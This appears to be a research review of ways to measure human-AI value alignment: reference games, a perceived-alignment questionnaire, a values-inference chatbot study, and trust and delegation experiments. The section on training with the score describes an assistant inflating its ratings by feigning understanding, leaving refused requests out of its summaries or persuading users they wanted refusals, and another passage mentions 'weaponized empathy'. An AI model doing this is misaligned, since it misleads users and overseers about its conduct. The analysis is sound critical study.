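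| Partners | Correct figures, first to last block | Correct baskets, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 80% to over 90% |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |
| Person and model | 54% to about 70% | Person directing: lowest start, no significant change. Model directing: 85% at first, then about 15 points lower per round |

Pairs of people improved in both studies, so typing doesn't prevent common ground. Mixed pairs, made up of a person and a model, did worst in both. Poelitz and colleagues cite the two studies as showing that people and AI can converge on shared terms, but that is a generous reading. In the Tangram study, the overlap between a mixed pair's successive descriptions of a figure rose only from about 0.23 to 0.30, while for pairs of people it rose from the same level to 0.43.

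Style explains part of the problem. People mostly described figures by what they resembled, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed triangles and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. Participants didn't reliably notice anything was wrong, as 59% of those paired with this version of the model thought their partner was human.

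The collapse with baskets may be partly due to how the researchers ran the model. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. After the first round, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track of the task rather than a misunderstanding. When they let two copies of GPT-5.2 reason before replying, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues still see no common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But most of these runs started with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right, so accuracy had almost no room to rise. They tried each setting only once or twice, and not with human partners.

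No one seems to have repeated these mixed-pair tests with the models released later in 2026, so the results are good evidence about GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in these settings but weaker evidence about what people can now expect from newer models.

### The same words without a shared history

Even a high overlap in wording may have nothing to do with common ground. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, checked this by creating artificial pairs. They combined a round in which one pair described a figure with a round in which a different pair described the same figure at about the same stage. If partners have built up their own names for things, their words should overlap more within a real pair than within an artificial one.

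The 42 pairs of people overlapped more in the words they used than invented pairs did, and the difference grew over time. For 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, the overlap was close to its maximum in both real and invented pairs, because the partners were the same model describing the same picture.

The method could improve other measures too. Poelitz and colleagues counted the phrases that a person and GPT-4.1 both used, but even two strangers would share some phrases, such as "yellow" for a yellow piece. Comparing each person's phrases with those of a model that had worked with someone else would show how much of the shared vocabulary came from working together.

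### Shared reference and shared priorities

In all these games, the researchers supply the goal. Both partners work toward the same target pattern, and the result is either right or wrong. Success shows that the partners mean the same pieces by the same words and know which pieces are already in place. Because the puzzle never requires trade-offs, it doesn't test whether they would make the same ones.

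A user and an assistant still have to understand what each other is referring to in order to share priorities through conversation. If the assistant misunderstands which student the user means, the two can't properly discuss how much that student's hardship matters. Repeated failure in the puzzle would therefore be a bad sign for alignment on values, even though success doesn't indicate such alignment.

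The dialogue acts have the same limitation. "Which student do you mean?" and "Does a family emergency outweigh the deadline?" both count as clarifications, so an assistant could score well by asking many questions of the first kind and none of the second. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* gives a benchmark one point if it requires a model to use information from earlier turns, and two if it tests whether the model establishes, maintains or repairs common ground. But a benchmark could earn both points without involving any priorities.

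The shared view, which helped most in the puzzle, might help much less with values. The user can see at a glance that a puzzle piece is wrong, but a refusal in the outbox doesn't show what would have changed the assistant's decision. To spot a wrong priority, the user has to see the options the assistant rejected.

### A puzzle with competing goals

A modified puzzle could test priorities directly. The design below is a new suggestion that nobody has tried.

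The pieces become floor tiles scored on two qualities, low price and durability. Several tiles fit each of the four places, and there is no target pattern. Only the user knows how much each quality matters, and only the model has the tiles' scores. The partners choose the first two tiles together, and the model then chooses the other two alone. If they chose all four together, the user could approve or reject each tile, and the model would never need to infer the user's reasons.

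Suppose the user's weights are 0.3 for low price and 0.7 for durability, but the model takes them to be 0.6 and 0.4.

| Tile | Low price | Durability | Total for the user | Total by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Spiral | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The model chooses the striped tile, and the user loses 0.24 points. "The striped one" refers to the same tile for both of them, so a measure of shared reference would not detect a problem.

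Researchers could measure shared reference by checking whether the model picks up the tile the user names, and shared priorities by counting the points the user loses on tiles the model chooses alone. They could label each clarification as being about a tile, the state of the floor or a trade-off. As in the scouting game, they could also ask the user to guess the model's estimate of the weights. New tiles in each round would stop the model from succeeding by repeating earlier choices.

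Borrowing the idea of invented pairs, researchers could also score the model's choices by the weights of a user it never worked with. If the model does as well for that user as for its own partner, it has probably learned what people generally want from a floor but nothing particular to its partner.

Assigning participants the weights, as in the scouting game, would test only how well people communicate them. Participants could instead use their own priorities and choose the last two tiles themselves before seeing the model's choice. They would then need to see the scores for those tiles, and their choices might be inconsistent.

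The researchers would also have to stop users from typing "0.3 and 0.7" in the first message, because that would turn the test into one of memory and arithmetic. People who began using piece numbers to make themselves clear to GPT-4.1 would probably state their weights as numbers too.

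## Asking users whether a system understands and acts on their values

Researchers who study people's real priorities, rather than weights assigned for an experiment, usually have no correct answers to compare a system with, but they can ask users how well the system fits them. The answers measure perceived value alignment, which is how far users judge, from the system's observed behaviour, that it shares their values, goals and preferences. Actual alignment is the match between the values the system pursues and the user's values.

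### When perception and alignment differ

A system can seem better or worse aligned than it is. The user in the email case would have rated the assistant highly until the family emergency, because it had refused only requests the user would have refused. A commander, by contrast, can think the scouts are after gold even though they have the weights almost right.

Perceived alignment still matters because people use it to decide what to delegate and what to correct. But it is good evidence of actual alignment only if users have seen the system make choices that reveal its priorities. Hegemann and colleagues argue that tests of particular tasks are little help in predicting what a system will do elsewhere, and that users' perceptions generalize further. They didn't test this, and a user's impression also comes from a limited set of situations.

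### From 1,429 statements to 13

Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale because researchers had each been measuring alignment with their own questions, which made results hard to compare. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded the statements to fit any system, mostly with a language model's help, and removed those that were repetitive, irrelevant or too specific. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or questionnaire design then rated the relevance of each remaining statement from 1 to 4, and the team kept those that averaged above 2.5.

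| Stage | People | Statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and editing | – | 274 of 1,429 |
| Expert ratings | 7 | 106 |
| Exploratory factor analysis | 518 | 15 |
| Confirmatory factor analysis | 259 | 13 |
| Comparison with other questionnaires | 225 | 13 |
| Contrast tests | 658 | 13 |

The counts exclude answers the researchers removed as careless. Before that screening, the exploratory stage had 607 people according to the paper's abstract, but 601 according to its method section. The 225 people in the comparison came from the confirmatory sample, and the researchers added newly recruited participants for the contrast tests.

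Hegemann and colleagues, like Sanneman, used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying impression, called a factor. A statement's loading measures how closely its answers follow the factor, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

In the exploratory stage, each participant watched or read one of six scenarios and rated all 106 statements. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a travel chatbot and a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will. One common rule for choosing the number of factors gave eight, and another gave six. The researchers chose two factors because a plot of how much each additional factor explained levelled off after the second. They then dropped 32 statements that were not related closely enough to either factor and 56 that were related to both.

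The researchers had defined perceived alignment in terms of values, goals and preferences, but the factors didn't match those three categories. The first factor, which they called value understanding, has eight statements, such as that the system "knows why I prefer a certain action". The second, value manifestation, has five, such as that the system "led me away from what I wanted". Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, advise revisiting the earlier steps when factors differ from what the theory predicted. Hegemann and colleagues instead explain the result by arguing that users can't observe a system's values directly and have to infer them from what it does. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the factors.

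In the confirmatory stage, the researchers tested the two-factor model on new people. If the model is right, two statements on the same factor should correlate at about the product of their loadings. For example, two manifestation statements have loadings of 0.84 and 0.80, so their correlation should be about 0.67. The predicted correlations typically differed from the observed ones by about 0.05. The other measures of fit were also good, though one only just met the usual standard (an RMSEA of 0.058, where the limit is 0.06). But the researchers dropped two statements after looking at this sample, so the 13-statement version still needs to be tested on another sample.

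### Working out a score

Users answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The manifestation statements all describe something going wrong, so the scorer replaces each answer *x* with 6 − *x*. Each factor's score is the average of its statements, and the overall score is the average of the two factors:

score = (value understanding + value manifestation) / 2

Suppose the user whose assistant refused the extension fills in the scale:

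| Factor | Answers | After reversal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 2, 3, 2 | – | 3.25 |
| Manifestation | 5, 4, 5, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1.6 |

The overall score is 2.4. A plain average of all 13 answers would be 2.6, because understanding has more statements and would count for more. Nobody has yet established a typical score, so 2.4 is only useful for comparison with the score for another system, another version or an earlier date.

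Hegemann and colleagues suggest that high understanding with low manifestation could mean that a system knows what the user wants but lacks the ability or permission to do it. This assistant had both the ability and the permission but lacked a correct idea of the user's priorities. A gap between the factors can therefore also mean that the user overestimates how much the system understands.

The scale also has a short form with three statements per factor. Its overall scores correlated at 0.96 with those of the full scale, but the researchers calculated this from the same answers they had used to choose the six statements.

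### Reliability and trust

A reliable scale gives scores with little random noise. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of statements, *k*, and with the average correlation between them, *r*:

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Alpha was high for both manifestation (0.91) and understanding (0.89). By this formula, the five manifestation statements must correlate at about 0.66 on average, and the eight understanding statements at about 0.50. The statements in each group therefore measure something in common, but alpha would be just as high if they only measured how much people liked the system.

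To find out what the scores measure, Hegemann and colleagues compared them with established questionnaires. Trust in the system correlated at 0.64 with manifestation and 0.60 with understanding. How creepy people found the system correlated at −0.54 and −0.45, while the correlations with a general liking for technology were below 0.2. These results are roughly what we would expect from a measure of alignment, since people should trust a system more if it seems to understand and act on their values.

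Manifestation scores correlated most strongly, at 0.67, with the part of the trust questionnaire about reliability and competence. The researchers had predicted this, because both concern whether a system produces the results people want. A low manifestation score could therefore come from a system with the wrong priorities or from one that is bad at its job.

### A careful car and the wrong London

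The contrast tests compared a better and a worse version of each of two systems. In one pair of videos, a self-driving car turned left across traffic, either waiting for the other cars to stop or taking a risk. In the other pair, a user asked a travel chatbot to plan a budget trip to London. One version planned it correctly, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The percentages below express it as the chance that a random person who saw the better version gave a higher score than a random person who saw the worse one, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread. If the scores were unrelated to the version, the chance would be 50%.

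| Score | Careful or risky car | Right or wrong London |
|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | *d* = 0.81 (72%) | *d* = 0.96 (75%) |
| Understanding | *d* = 0.24 (57%) | *d* = 0.45 (63%) |
| Overall | *d* = 0.64 (68%) | *d* = 0.83 (72%) |

So the scale can distinguish good behaviour from bad, especially through the manifestation score. With the short form, the difference in understanding between the two cars was no longer statistically significant.

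These tests show less about values. Sending someone to the wrong country is mainly a factual mistake, which an agent that shared all the traveller's priorities could still make. Ignoring the budget is closer to a mismatch in priorities, but the same version made both mistakes, so the test can't separate their effects. The risky turn could reflect either a preference for speed or bad driving.

The tests also didn't check whether scores depend on how well a system matches a particular person's values. Almost anyone would prefer the careful car and the right London. If the scale measures alignment with the user's own values, people with different values should score the same system differently. Researchers could ask participants beforehand how they trade comfort against cost, then show everyone the same two itineraries, one with a cheap hotel far from the centre and the other with an expensive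 hotel nearby. Each itinerary should get higher scores from the people whose priorities it fits.

Participants in all these studies watched or read about a system without working with it. One statement is about whether the system's interpretation of the user's input was disappointing, but someone watching a video of a car has given the car no input. Participants also never had to correct a system or wait to see whether it learned anything, and the impression of being understood probably depends largely on those experiences.

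*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 409 participants rated systems they had used. Each participant answered one or both of two new questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how well a partner does its part in a joint activity, for example by making its aims clear. It draws on the theory that partners need common ground to predict each other's actions. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, including the user's own contribution.

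Neither questionnaire directly measures agreement about values, but one of the studies suggests a better contrast than the two Londons. In it, 182 people corrected factual errors in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version helped with the corrections but also simplified the text, which conflicted with the user's goal. Testing the Perceived Value Alignment Scale on a chatbot like this could show whether the scale detects a conflict of aims even when the chatbot is good at the task.

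### Two factors or two kinds of wording

The manifestation statements are all worded negatively and the understanding statements are all worded positively, so the two factors could reflect the wording as well as two impressions of a system. Stefana and colleagues warn that negative statements sometimes form their own factor even when a questionnaire measures only one thing.

Researchers often mix positive and negative statements because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. But *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a type of carelessness in which people answer according to what they expect the statements to say, which is usually something affirmative. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) studied a 36-item questionnaire completed by 1,112 Turkish students, 11% of whom failed an attention check.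 All six of the questionnaire's reversed statements were among the ten most affected by careless answers. The researchers also cite simulations in which just 10% of respondents answering reversed statements carelessly were enough to produce false factors.

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) found something similar when it tested a 12-item trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars. The questionnaire's designers had intended it to measure one thing, but a model with a separate factor for the five negative statements fitted much better. The paper interprets that factor as distrust. As evidence that distrust is more than low trust, it reports that positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only at −0.17 with distrust. However, a habit of agreeing with statements could produce the same pattern, because it raises scores for trust,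 distrust and positive emotions alike.

Anyone who gives the same answer *x* to every statement on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale gets an overall score of (*x* + 6 − *x*) / 2, which is always 3. The overall score is therefore fairly well protected against a habit of agreeing, but the separate factor scores aren't. Someone who answers 4 throughout scores 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, the same pattern that supposedly shows that a system understands its user but can't act accordingly.

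The way the researchers chose statements may have made the problem worse. They removed statements related to both factors, and positive statements about a system's actions would tend to be among them, because they share their subject with one factor and their wording with the other. One positive manifestation statement, about whether the user can influence the system's decisions, remained until the confirmatory stage, where it failed with a loading of only 0.27. Its wording may explain the low loading, but the participants were also watching a video and couldn't influence the system.

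Wording probably doesn't fully explain the two factors. The difference between the careful and risky cars was more than three times as large for manifestation as for understanding. If both factors measured the same impression in different words, the driving should have changed both scores by similar amounts. Hegemann and colleagues also removed many careless answers, and their negative statements avoid the word "not", which Stefana and colleagues identify as especially confusing.

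The two factors may also have separated partly because different scenarios were combined. *Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* suggests that extra factors in that scale may come partly from wording and partly from analysing religious and nonreligious people together. Hegemann and colleagues analysed all six scenarios together, including one with a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas. People could easily think that this chatbot followed the conversation but reject what it said, and approve of how a careful car drove without thinking that it understood them. The two factors might describe differences between systems better than differences between users of the same system.

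Researchers could test whether wording explains the factors by adding positive statements about actions and negative ones about understanding, such as "This system has no idea why I made that choice." If the statements still group by subject, the factors are probably real. Until then, the overall score is safer for comparing systems, and a gap between scores on the factors needs support from other evidence.

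### Understanding without priorities

None of the 13 statements mentions values or covers the trade-offs the system would make. Several of the understanding statements are closer to measuring whether the system seems human, for example whether its identity is similar to the user's. A charming chatbot with different priorities from the user's could score higher on these than a program that sorts email exactly as the user would like.

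Three of the eight statements about understanding come from a questionnaire in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (Liang and Banks, 2025). The questionnaire measures users' sense of sharing meaning with an AI system. Hegemann and colleagues point out that a system can interpret a situation the same way the user does without acting on the user's priorities, as with the striped tile in the floor puzzle.

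The understanding score also leaves out what users think the system has understood. Two people could give the same assistant full marks, one because they think it puts care first and the other because they think it puts consistency first. At least one of them would be wrong about the assistant, but their scores wouldn't show it. A second-order estimate needs to specify what the user thinks the system has understood, as the commanders' slider settings did in the scouting game.

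### Showing users what the system has inferred

The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit supplies some of that content by showing people what a chatbot has inferred about their values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people, mostly in their twenties, chat with a companion called Day for several weeks. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and its instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend without mentioning values. In a long interview afterwards, participants saw three things an AI had made from their conversations:

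- a map of the topics they had discussed, with evidence from the chats
- answers to questions about values, written as if by the participant
- a chart of 19 values, with the reasons for each rating.

In the second part, participants rated answers from four imitations of themselves without knowing how each had been made. Two of the five questions were the same for everyone, and the participants had written the other three as questions they might ask a potential friend.

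| What the imitation was based on | All questions | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 77% | 77% |
| The participant's answers to a values survey | 73% | 72% |
| Random values | 51% | 54% |
| The opposite of the participant | 35% | 25% |

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a later paper about the toolkit, highlights the gap between 77% and 25%. These are average ratings from 1 to 6 converted to percentages, not shares of correct answers. An imitation with random values still got 54% on the personal questions, so the 23-percentage-point difference is a fairer measure of what the chat history added. Participants also rated style and content together, so an answer could get a high rating for sounding like someone while misstating what they believed.

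People's ratings also didn't show how they ranked their values. One participant gave 6 out of 6 both to the imitation based on his chats and to the one meant to be his opposite, saying the two didn't contradict each other.

For the chart, the AI answered a 57-question survey as it predicted the participant would, and the researchers compared its answers with the participant's own. Scoring subtracts a person's average rating from their score for each value, so the chart shows what matters more or less to that person rather than how high their ratings are overall.

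The AI gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. If both had answered at random, they would have been within one point 44% of the time. For freedom to develop one's own ideas, the AI was within one point 75% of the time, but its score after correcting for chance was only 0.01. Most participants probably gave this value similar ratings, so the AI could get close without identifying who cared about it more. When participants compared the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought the one based on their own survey answers represented them better.

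The AI's reasons showed where some of its mistakes came from. It inferred that one participant didn't care much about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Another participant rated caring for nature 6 out of 6, but the AI rated it 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the AI to connect that with caring for nature. A single score would have hidden these mistakes. When users can see the reasons, they can say which inference was wrong, much as people in a conversation repair a misunderstanding.

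The participants' own answers weren't perfect either. One had misread several survey questions, and another thought that Korean respondents tended to choose the middle of the scale. So when the AI's answers differ from a participant's, the participant's aren't always right. Measuring actual alignment would require better evidence of what participants value, such as the choices they make when they have to give something up.

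### When an explanation changes the user's mind

Yun and colleagues treat their participants' judgements as evidence of perceived alignment, because a persuasive explanation can change a judgement without making the system more accurate. One participant had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the AI's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Failing to mention something in a month of casual chat is weak evidence of not valuing it, and his agreement didn't make the AI's answer any better supported, though he may have learned something about himself.

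If he rated the system's understanding after reading the explanation, he would probably give it a higher score. Yun and colleagues propose adding friction to such explanations, for example by asking users for their own view first and giving reasons against an inference as well as for it. Researchers could also record people's answers before and after they read an explanation.

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot's apparent understanding is used to steer people or get information out of them. A system could represent someone's values accurately, and that person might well feel understood, even as the system used those values to sell them something they will regret.

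### Training a system on the score

Hegemann and colleagues suggest using their scale as a reward in training. Users could fill in the scale's short form after an interaction, and a model could learn to predict their answers. Or a language model could read the conversation and answer for the user, although nobody knows how well its answers would match the user's. Either method would at least reward something closer to what users care about than a preference between two replies is.

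The researchers recognize that a system trained this way may learn to seem to understand users' values without actually understanding them, and the scoring formula could easily reward this. If the email assistant still refuses the extension but adds a paragraph about how hard the decision must be for the user, its understanding score might rise from 3.25 to 4.25. That would raise the overall score from 2.4 to 2.9, even though the student gets the same answer.

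Rewarding only the manifestation score would remove this incentive, but users can judge only the actions they notice. An assistant could raise its score by leaving refused requests out of its daily summary, or by persuading the user that they had wanted a refusal all along.

Hegemann and colleagues recommend combining the score with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression, and revalidating the scale on systems trained to score well on it. For the email assistant, the user could decide how to handle a sample of difficult requests before seeing what the assistant would do. If ratings rise during training but the assistant's decisions don't get closer to the user's, the assistant has probably learned to please the user without learning what the user values.

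## Whether higher measured alignment improves trust and joint results

Suppose the email assistant learns to put serious hardship before consistency, as its user would. The user may trust it more, think it does a better job, or leave the inbox to it for longer, and the replies may actually improve by the user's own standards. Any of these can happen without the others. A user might trust the assistant completely and still answer bereaved students personally, or distrust it but leave it in charge during a hospital stay because nobody else is available. Evidence about any one of trust, perceived performance, objective performance and willingness to delegate is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

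### A search for gunmen

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Shreyas Bhat and colleagues had students search a simulated town for armed gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a software agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, but students who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. Before each mission, the students set a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time.

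Every student completed three missions, each with a different agent. The non-learner had fixed weights for health and time and assumed that the student shared them. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights to predict how the student would react, but based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive learner based its recommendations on its estimate of the student's weights.

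The learning agents had to allow for students who followed advice they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so they assumed that:

P(follow) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

Here *t* is the student's trust, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the chance that the student would have picked the recommended option anyway. If *t* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, the student follows 80% of recommendations. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two share priorities.

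In the first experiment, with 30 students, the learning agents started from an estimate that fitted earlier participants at the same university. In the second, with 24 other students, the agents started by treating every set of weights as equally likely.

| Average result | Starting estimate | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
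| | Uninformed | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uninformed | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | Informed | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| | Uninformed | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uninformed | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the agent started with an informed estimate of the student's values, adapting to the student had no measurable benefit, probably because there was little left to learn. Students intended to rely on the adaptive learner less than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its shifting recommendations made it less predictable. If so, the agent improved its estimate without making sure the student understood that anything had changed.

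With an uninformed start, students trusted the adaptive learner more, followed it more often and found the work less frustrating. They also thought they had performed better. The non-adaptive learner did almost no better than the non-learner. It was also learning the student's priorities, but it didn't act on them, so students couldn't give it credit for understanding them.

Team performance did not differ significantly between the agents in either experiment. The score was an average of the percentages of health and time left, weighted by the student's own weights. A mission that ended with 90% of health and 20% of time left would score 76 for a student who gave health a weight of 0.8, but 55 for one who gave it 0.5. Scores varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 14 to 20 points, so a sample of 24 could easily miss a real gain of six points from adapting.

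Students' average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, even though a different starting estimate for learning shouldn't affect a system that doesn't learn. Its fixed weights had probably changed too. If so, the second experiment mostly shows how much harm bad weights do, and a sensible default might have worked as well as learning. Defaults work best when users have similar priorities, and most of these students cared more about health than time. A default would be less useful for managing lecturers' inboxes, because lecturers disagree about whether the same decision is mercy or favouritism.

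### Triage decisions with no right answer

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment, which studies whether people delegate more readily to systems that decide as they would. It began with battlefield triage, where experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned an evaluation in which triage professionals would choose whom to delegate to without knowing whether the decisions came from an aligned algorithm, an ordinary one or a person.

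In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) argue that researchers focus on training systems to align but also need to test whether users find those systems better and trust them more. Both worked on the programme's evaluation.

The programme scores people on attributes such as merit focus, which is how much they prioritize patients based on the patients' moral responsibility for what happened. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one way to match a system to these scores. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option whose rating is closest to the person's score. In an invented example, a medic's merit focus is 0.8, and the model rates treating the victim first at 0.9 and treating the attacker first at 0.1. The system chooses to treat the victim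 first because 0.9 is closer to 0.8.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in a pilot study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. They gave 263 civilians without medical training four triage choices, then showed them a decision-maker who had chosen the same or the opposite way in similar cases. When the choices matched, participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating. The correlation between matching choices and trust was about 0.15 among participants from Reddit and 0.22 among those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. However, the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach, so some of the link comes from measuring alignment twice.

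Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw explanations. Seeing one multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when participants disagreed with the decision and 1.1 when they agreed. These estimates point the opposite way from the paper's conclusion that explanations helped most when participants already agreed. Neither the overall effect of explanations nor this difference was statistically significant, so the pilot doesn't settle whether explanations help.

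McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's later evaluation in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The participants were 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, who might do the job themselves. The researchers assessed each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from aligned, baseline and misaligned systems. Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the aligned and baseline systems, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which met the programme's target for this phase.

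These two results are compatible. Suppose one medic rates their trust in the aligned system 5 and in the baseline 4, while a warier medic gives ratings of 2 and 1. Both would choose the aligned system every time, but the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only 0.32 because the medics differ in how trusting they are. A choice between the systems isn't affected by those differences because each medic compares both systems.

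McVay and colleagues also found that the attribute assessments predicted how people ordered treatment and evacuation in a virtual reality exercise, which suggests that the scores reflect priorities people act on. But none of these studies can show that alignment leads to better care, because the researchers deliberately chose scenarios with no agreed right answer.

### Choosing a system and letting it act

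A medic who thinks no machine should decide who gets treated can still say which of two machines is less bad. The 85% figure therefore shows which system medics prefer, but not how many would let either one decide.

In Lee's (2024) study, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, 132 participants each chose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic to treat, balancing profit, relationships with patients and medical severity. They then saw the choices of a human or automated collaborator and could keep their own or switch. Nobody switched to a collaborator whose goals conflicted with theirs. Among collaborators with similar goals, participants delegated more often to humans than to automation. Shared goals seem to have been necessary for delegation here but not sufficient. However, participants had already made their own choices, so delegating saved them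 no effort. People with more patients to assess might accept a collaborator whose goals match theirs less closely.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. They measured the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each. For someone who put friendship above achievement, the replies were:

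| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reason only | Stay home | A friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
| Matches both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches the decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |

The most popular advisor recommended the supposedly wrong option. People may like advice that uses their own values to make the best case for something they hadn't considered. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred option from the values questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. Many people who put friendship first might have stayed home that evening anyway, and for them this advisor would have matched both their decision and their reason for it.

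The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and this time they could reject all three advisors. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when an advisor would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Those willing to let an advisor act split almost evenly among the three, although they had to choose without seeing how any of them would handle the task.

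People with the strongest priorities were also less willing to accept help with drafting. The third of participants whose competing values differed most in importance refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third whose values differed least. This analysis was exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that better alignment leads to delegation, because clear priorities should be the easiest for a system to match. Some of these people may want to make such decisions themselves.

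Blind tests also prevent people from refusing to delegate just because the other party is an AI. In October 2025, British military medics took part in trials that used In the Moment's methods. According to Dstl's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics decided whether they would delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This isolates the effect of the AI's decisions. In the field, however, medics would know they were delegating to an AI, and some would refuse for that reason alone. The announcement gives no results.

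### Why the effects are weak or mixed

In some tasks, alignment can't affect trust or results much. The first gunmen experiment started with weights that already suited most students, and in the scouting game, where trust didn't differ significantly between groups, the scouts always reached their destination. But this doesn't explain the weak correlation in the triage studies, whose scenarios were designed to divide people.

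Competence could also matter more than shared values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. As an invented example, suppose misreading an email loses the user 5 points and making the wrong trade-off loses 3. Over 100 emails, an assistant with exactly the user's priorities misreads 20, for a loss of 100 points. Another assistant misreads 2 and makes 10 wrong trade-offs, for a loss of 40. The user should prefer the second assistant unless a wrong trade-off on some email would lose far more than 3 points.

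*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were much more likely to delegate to an AI if they believed it would be accurate. Their beliefs moved in the right direction as they saw how it performed, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Evidence that should have raised someone's confidence from 50% to 70% would have raised it to about 60%. A short study could therefore miss some of the effect of better alignment, because users would not yet have fully updated their beliefs about the improved system.

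Competence is a less convincing explanation for the triage results, because medics have less reason to judge one system more accurate than another if no answer is right. However, alignment still predicted only a small part of their trust.

Differences between measures probably explain more of the mixed results. Trust correlated at about 0.6 with scores on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, but at only about 0.2 with the match between people's triage decisions and a system's. In the first case, both numbers come from the same person's impression of the system, so anything that makes the person like it raises both. In the second, the researchers calculated alignment from decisions, and a few decisions are a noisy sample of someone's priorities. Noise weakens correlations:

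observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

If the true correlation between alignment and trust were 0.45, and the reliability were 0.3 for the alignment measure and 0.8 for the trust measure, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.22. These reliabilities are made up, but scoring each choice 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, as in the pilot, could easily be that noisy. The true effect of alignment on trust may lie between the two reported figures.

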